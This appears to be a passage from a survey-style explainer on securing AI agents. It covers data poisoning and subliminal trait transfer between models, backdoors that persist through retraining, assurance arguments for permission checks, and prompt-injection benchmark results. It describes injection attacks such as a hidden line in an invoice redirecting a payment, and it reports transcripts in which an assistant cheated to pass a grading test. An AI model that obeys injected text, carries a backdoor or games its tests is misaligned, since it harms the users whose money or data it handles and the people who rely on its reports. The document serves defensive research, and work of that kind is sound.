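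If reading the data doesn't reveal the problem, the identity of the model that wrote it may be the only warning. The record should name the exact version of that model and include its instructions, because the preference in the cat experiment came from an instruction that wasn't in the training data. The record helps only if someone notices a fault in the teacher. A developer can then identify every dataset the teacher wrote and test the students for the same fault. The tests should also cover similar traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire traits related to the teacher's own.

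### Data that is harmful only in combination

Testing each supplier's data separately can miss behavior that appears only when a model is trained on the combined data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without that instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

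The researchers ruled out longer training as the cause, because training for the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists produced no German. They offer a simple model of what happens. Suppose the student's tendency to use German is:

tendency = a × (number task) + b × (Michael)

Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In the first 5,000 lists, both features are always present, so the data determines only the sum a + b. Training ties most of the tendency to the number task, so the student answers ordinary questions in English. The clean lists contain number tasks without German, which pushes a towards 0 and leaves b to account for the German. The student then uses German whenever the name appears.

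An auditor who checked either set of lists would have found nothing wrong. A record of the final mixture would let the auditor train a small test model on the same combination, but they would still have to guess which trigger to try. The effect doesn't depend on a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues got a similar result with bird names copied from a book published in 1838, so recording which model wrote the data wouldn't catch every case.

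### Training on agents' transcripts

Developers also fine-tune models on records of agents' earlier work. Suppose the company behind the invoice assistant collects sessions in which the assistant completed a payment. In one, the assistant followed the hidden line in the plumber's invoice and paid the stranger. Without its labels, the transcript looks like a successful example, and a model trained on many like it could learn to obey instructions in invoices.

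The company should therefore keep several records with each transcript:

| Record from the session | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Integrity labels and sources | Find actions that untrusted content may have influenced |
| Confidentiality labels | Exclude or edit sessions that contain private data |
| Model version and full instructions | Trace traits the model may pass on |
| Permission decisions and approvals | Avoid presenting a refused call as a good example |

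Applying the run-time rules strictly to training would be impractical. If a model inherited the combined labels of its training data, one untrusted transcript would make everything it wrote untrusted. If some transcripts were private to Alice and others to Bob, neither customer could use a model trained on both. The company would have to remove private details or get permission to use them, and someone would have to decide which untrusted sessions are safe to include. A mistake in that decision could affect every user of the new model, just as a mistaken endorsement in Prudentia could affect everything that follows it.

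Keeping the instructions in training transcripts is especially important, because training may raise the rate of misaligned answers under those instructions but not under normal ones. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used transcripts in which an assistant cheated to satisfy a grading test, under instructions that asked it only to pass. After training on these transcripts alone, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 6.7% under the same instructions, about the same as before training. When the transcripts made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers under normal instructions, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instructions from the cheating transcripts, but didn't rise under normal instructions. A company that had deleted the instructions from its transcripts wouldn't know which instructions to test the model under.

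### Recorded origin and estimated influence

A provenance record can show that a document was in the training set and who supplied it, but not whether it affected a particular answer. For a training set D and a document d, the influence on an answer is:

influence of d = P(answer | trained on D) − P(answer | trained on D without d)

Here P is the probability that the model gives the answer. Calculating this exactly would require training a second model for every document, so researchers estimate it.

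Even an exact measure of each document's influence could mislead an investigator. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used. Removing one leaves 499, which should still be enough for the attack to work, so each document's influence is close to zero even though together they cause the whole problem. If the provenance record shows that one contributor supplied all 500, the investigator can examine them as a group.

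Data can also have a large influence on a model's behavior without its supplier being to blame. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the student gave no German answers without the clean lists, so those lists had a large influence on the German answers. An investigator who looked only at influence might accuse the supplier of the clean lists, but the record would show which lists came from the teacher with the German instruction.

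### Repairing a model

Once a company has used its records to find the models trained on bad data, it can remove the data from future training, warn customers and test those models. Deleting the data doesn't repair the models, because training has already changed their weights, and they generate answers from those weights without access to the original files.

Further training on clean data might help remove a backdoor, but it isn't reliable. It slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7% after the last. Graf and colleagues warn that developers may have to retrain a model from scratch if its pretraining data was poisoned.

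A company that kept checkpoints and recorded the order of its data could restart training from the last checkpoint before the first bad document. This would save little training after a pretraining attack. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through the run. Restarting would be much more useful if the bad data was only in the fine-tuning set, since the company could return to the model it had before fine-tuning.

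Until it has a clean model, the company can limit what its agents may do. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, least privilege and human approval for risky commands. Taint tracking offers less protection here, because Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger is ordinary text that can appear in the user's own request. FIDES labels what a model reads during a session, not what it learned in training, so it would treat the resulting command as trusted. A permission check would block the command if the agent had no permission to run it, regardless of why the model proposed it.

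## How much assurance do these controls give?

A permission check can stop a command from a backdoored model, but only if the check itself works. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a given property, based on stated evidence and assumptions. It is easier to judge for one precise claim than for a whole system, so consider this claim about the assistant that pays the plumber:

*The agent never pays a recipient named only in untrusted content.*

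The claim doesn't cover the amount, a repeated payment or a choice between two trusted payees. An assistant that never paid anyone would also satisfy it, so the developer has to show separately that legitimate payments go through.

### An argument for the claim

Suppose the assistant uses a design like AgentCap's, in which a separate program checks every call. The argument starts from a payment that has gone through and works backwards:

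1. Every payment call passes the check, so the check must have allowed this one.
2. Nobody can forge a permission, so the policy engine must have approved the payment.
3. The policy protects the recipient argument, so the engine must have checked where the account number came from.
4. The labels are right, so the number must have appeared in a source that really is trustworthy.
5. The payment tool does what its description says, so the money went to that account and nowhere else.

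If all five premises are true, the claim follows. None of them is about the model's behaviour, so the argument holds even if an attacker chooses every call the model proposes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe AgentCap's guarantee as deterministic in this sense. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although a particular payment might still reach the right person.

Each premise needs its own evidence:

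| Premise | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment call passes the check | A code review that looks for every route to the bank; a match between the bank's statement and the gateway's log | A browser in which the user is still logged in to the bank |
| Nobody can forge a permission | The signature scheme's security proof; a review of how the company stores its keys | A stolen signing key |
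| The policy protects the recipient | A review of every argument that affects where money goes; tests that change one argument at a time | A tool that edits saved payees, with no rule for its arguments |
| The labels are right | A review of who can write to each source; tests that follow marked values through the system | An untrusted note that the system stores as trusted |
| The payment tool does what its description says | A review of the tool's code; trial payments compared with the resulting transactions | An update that changes where the tool sends money |

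A proof covers every case, but only within the mathematical description it starts from. The proof for a signature scheme doesn't show that the company keeps its key secret. A code review examines the real program, but the reviewer may miss something. Tests can show that a premise is false, but not that it holds in cases nobody tried. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran 593 tests of AgentCap's parts. These are good evidence against common programming errors, but not against a missing label in a policy. Logs show what happened in real use. If the bank's statement lists a payment from the assistant and the gateway's log doesn't, the payment bypassed the gateway.

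The approved call must also be the one that runs, so Li and colleagues designed PACE to freeze each call and to cancel it if the policy or the recorded data changes before it runs.

Security engineers have called a program that makes checks like these a reference monitor since the 1970s. It must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these requirements to compare defences, and notes that a system is harder to verify when a language model writes its policy.

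One survey found labels poorly specified in every system it covered. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so if the user pastes in a stranger's text, it is wrongly labeled as trusted. The survey also reports that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate payments.

Gathering evidence about tools is also hard to automate. Li and colleagues' proof for PACE assumes that a tool has no hidden effects and makes no undeclared calls. PACE can check that a developer has declared how a tool behaves, but not that the declaration is true.

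### Guarantees and test results

The argument guarantees that if its premises are true, no wrongful payments will occur, however often an attacker tries. But it gives no probability that the premises are true. A test measures the share of particular attacks that succeeded in particular conditions. It can reveal flaws that nobody thought to list as premises, but its results apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

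A score of zero is still a rate. Suppose each trial is an independent random draw with the same unknown probability p that the attack succeeds. The chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test | Successful attacks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| PACE-P, attacks that adapted to the defence | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
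| AgentCap with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo | 0 of 949 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answers. Li and colleagues report 11.4% for the 30 trials because they used a different, two-sided method.

Even at a true success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

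### Why chosen attacks are not random draws

These bounds don't really apply to the tests, because nobody drew the attacks at random from those that an agent will face.

The trials also overlap, because AgentDojo's 949 cases come from only 97 user tasks. Each task appears in about ten cases, so one mistake in a policy could affect many cases at once. If the cases for each task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 97 independent results, and the upper bound would be 3.0% instead of 0.3%.

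Real attackers can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The difference suggests that attacks succeeded early against some targets and kept failing against others, so a single average rate doesn't describe either group well.

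An attacker can also choose attacks to suit the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. In one experiment, a filter called PIGuard protected the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded, but the generated ones succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time in the banking environment. Both rates were higher than the fixed attacks had achieved with no defence. Blocking every attack in a fixed set therefore doesn't show that a defence will block others. PIGuard tries to recognise malicious text, however, so this result doesn't show that a permission check would fail in the same way.

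The same benchmark suggests that attacks succeed more often when the user's request leaves more to the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks on banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. A test made up mostly of precise requests would therefore understate the risk to someone who asks an assistant to deal with the bills.

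Researchers can test the controls separately from the model's own resistance to attack by assuming that this resistance has already failed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test that inserted the attacker's tool call directly instead of waiting for the model to propose it. Of 609 attacks in AgentDojo, 18 succeeded, but none of the attempts to steal data did. This is a better test of the argument above, because that argument has to hold for any call the model might make.

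Logs from real use cover real tasks instead of artificial ones, but they usually contain few attacks. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a seven-day deployment of PACT, a system that checks the provenance of each argument. PACT blocked all 13 observed attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. By the formula above, 0 successes in 13 trials gives an upper bound of about 21% on the attack success rate, and the count wouldn't include an attack that nobody noticed. The paper cautions against treating the study as a comprehensive field trial.

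### An attack designed for Progent

Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested most outside checks in the same way that once made defences inside the model look strong. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who examined twelve of those earlier defences. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

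To see whether an outside check would hold up better, Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, in which a language model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. They used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and as the rule-writer, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. Their new attack targeted the assumption that untrusted text won't persuade the rule-writing model to permit a harmful call. The table gives average attack success rates over three runs:

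| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The assumption held against this attack, since the average rate didn't rise. But Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the new wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They don't analyse why some attacks still succeeded. The workspace results can't show whether Progent helped, because the model ignored those attacks even without it. In the other two environments, Progent reduced the average rate from about 39% to about 6%.

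Progent's developers had already tested attacks on the rule-writing model. With GPT-4o, they reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, which the new results broadly match. Under the standard attack, however, the protection reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of this kind. They describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They didn't test automatically optimised attacks that use the model's internal details, or attacks that use only actions the agent is already permitted to take.

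### Attacks on the user's own task

An attacker may not need a forbidden tool if the user's task already requires one the attacker can use. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such attacks, which they call task tampering, in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says the order record determines the refund. The record supports $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so if it paid the buyer's claim, only the amount would be wrong.

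Zhang and colleagues count text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority over, however the text is worded. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false reason would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Zhang and colleagues tested five models. The table shows averages for some of the defences:

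| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |

Each combination of model and defence was tested in 1,433 attacked runs. Because many runs came from the same case, the uncertainty was calculated by resampling whole cases instead of single runs. The 95% interval for Progent's effect on attack success ran from a reduction of 4.0 percentage points to an increase of 0.6, so Progent may have made no difference.

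Progent's rules work best when a harmful call differs from the calls the task needs, but that assumption failed here. In a closer look at GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents proposed. In the payments example, this would mean that the policy hadn't protected the right argument. If a rule allows refunds but doesn't tie the amount to the order record, the buyer can still influence the amount.

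The detector failed for a different reason. It relied on injected text being recognizable as an attempt to redirect the agent. Attacks that gave the agent a new objective succeeded against it only 2.4% of the time, but attacks that made false factual claims succeeded 12.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that checks accept each important argument only from a source with authority to set it, and that detectors also consider whether the source has that authority. They report no response from the defences' developers. Such checks could greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL, which required such arguments to come from trusted fields, reduced attack success to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack.

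These rates don't show how common task tampering is, because Zhang and colleagues designed every case around it. The users in these cases also state which source settles the disputed decision. Real users often won't, which leaves a policy with nothing explicit to enforce.

### Frameworks that don't check arguments

Some agents check the format of an argument but not its value. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. By default, all three could reject an account number in the wrong format but not a valid number that belonged to a stranger.

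Choosing an agent's tools doesn't authorise everything the agent does with them. To demonstrate this gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed where a simulated merchant received payments, and LangChain ran it. ScopeGate, a checking program built for the study, refused the same call because the new account wasn't on an approved list.

The paper reports no response from the frameworks' developers. It presents the findings as design choices that the developers could strengthen, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which might provide more protection.

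ScopeGate requires approved lists and spending limits to come from people, never from a model's output, even indirectly. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see why earlier calls had failed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test. If these test cases were random samples, the upper bounds on the rates would be about 6% and 10% for successful attacks, respectively, and 26% for wrongly refused calls.

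The tests also found that an earlier version of ScopeGate let a malformed amount past its payment limit. Mellafe Zuvic fixed the bug by requiring the amount to be a finite number within the permitted range. All five premises could be true of a system with a similar bug in its recipient check, so a full argument also needs evidence that the checking program applies the policy correctly.

### Training the model or checking its actions

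Some researchers want to train the model itself to resist injection. Zhang and colleagues describe methods such as StruQ and SecAlign, which shape how a model treats trusted instructions and outside data. If a model could reliably tell the two apart, developers wouldn't need to list every tool and argument in advance. The model could handle requests that nobody anticipated and ignore injected instructions that affect only its written answer, which checks on tool calls can't stop.

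Models differ greatly in how well they resist injection. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion study of 27 models in which 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never attempted it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without a defence, attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1. Neither comparison separates the effect of training against injection from the effects of other differences between the models.

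Those who rely on outside checks reply that a low rate isn't a guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues argue that a model has no reliable internal boundary between instructions and data, so no amount of training can ensure that it will refuse. They cite one test in which attacks designed for StruQ and SecAlign succeeded about 100% and 88% of the time, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. They also quote OpenAI's view that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Narisetty and colleagues still value training as one layer of protection, but they would use ordinary code to determine what an agent may do.

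The two approaches affect different parts of the same calculation:

attack success = P(model proposes the harmful call) × P(check allows it, given that the model proposed it)

In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests with task-specific permissions, the larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of trials and the attack succeeded in 7.7%. The permission check therefore let through about one in eleven of the proposed calls. If training had reduced the proposals to 20% of trials and the check had performed equally well, attacks would have succeeded in about 1.8%. The real gain could be smaller, because an attacker can look for calls that the model will propose and the check will allow.

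A claim that something will never happen can rest only on the outside check, because only the check's part of the calculation can be zero by design. But every policy so far has had gaps in realistic tests, and where there is a gap, the model's own resistance is the only protection left. A company that can afford both should therefore use both.

### Harms outside the argument

An agent can do harm without calling a tool. It might give the user a misleading summary of a contract, or repeat a stranger's claim that the plumber has changed banks. If the user believes the claim and types in the new account number, the number now comes from the user, a trusted source, so the payment passes the check. An agent can also put harmful text in a permitted call. In 38 of Zhang and colleagues' 90 cases, the harm was in something the agent wrote, such as the body of an email, and rules for tool calls generally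 don't restrict the content of such text.

The agent can also make mistakes within its authority. It may pay the wrong saved payee or pay a bill that the user meant to dispute. Narrower permissions reduce the possible damage, but they can't show that the agent understood the request.

Secrets can leak without appearing in any tool call. TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing, and FIDES's explicit secrecy doesn't cover what someone can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Li and colleagues note that refusals can also reveal information. If PACE refuses a message only when it contains a secret, someone who sees the refusal learns that the message contained one. Li and colleagues don't prove a limit on how much an observer could learn this way.

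### What training-data records add

None of the five premises is about training data, because the argument is meant to hold for any model, including one with a backdoor. But the model could still affect the premises in two ways. First, some model files can run code when a program loads them, and that code could contact the bank without proposing a tool call. Signatures and safer file formats therefore help support the premise that every call passes the check. Second, a system may use a model as part of the check, as Progent does to write rules and ToolFence does to judge calls. The argument then depends on how that model behaves, and a record of its training data can help the company decide whether to trust it in that role.

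Records also connect test results to the model in use. An attack success rate applies only to the weights the researchers tested. If the test report includes a hash of those weights, the company can confirm that it has deployed the same model. It can then repeat the tests when the hash changes.

Provenance records can't show how a model will behave. Even a complete proof of training data would establish only what went into the model. A model trained on a dataset with no planted documents can still obey a hidden line in an invoice, because models learn from ordinary text to follow instructions. A record may also look clean when the data is harmful, as with the lists of numbers that passed one model's preferences to another. Examining the weights doesn't yet solve these problems. Mellafe Zuvic describes detecting backdoors in weights as an open research problem.
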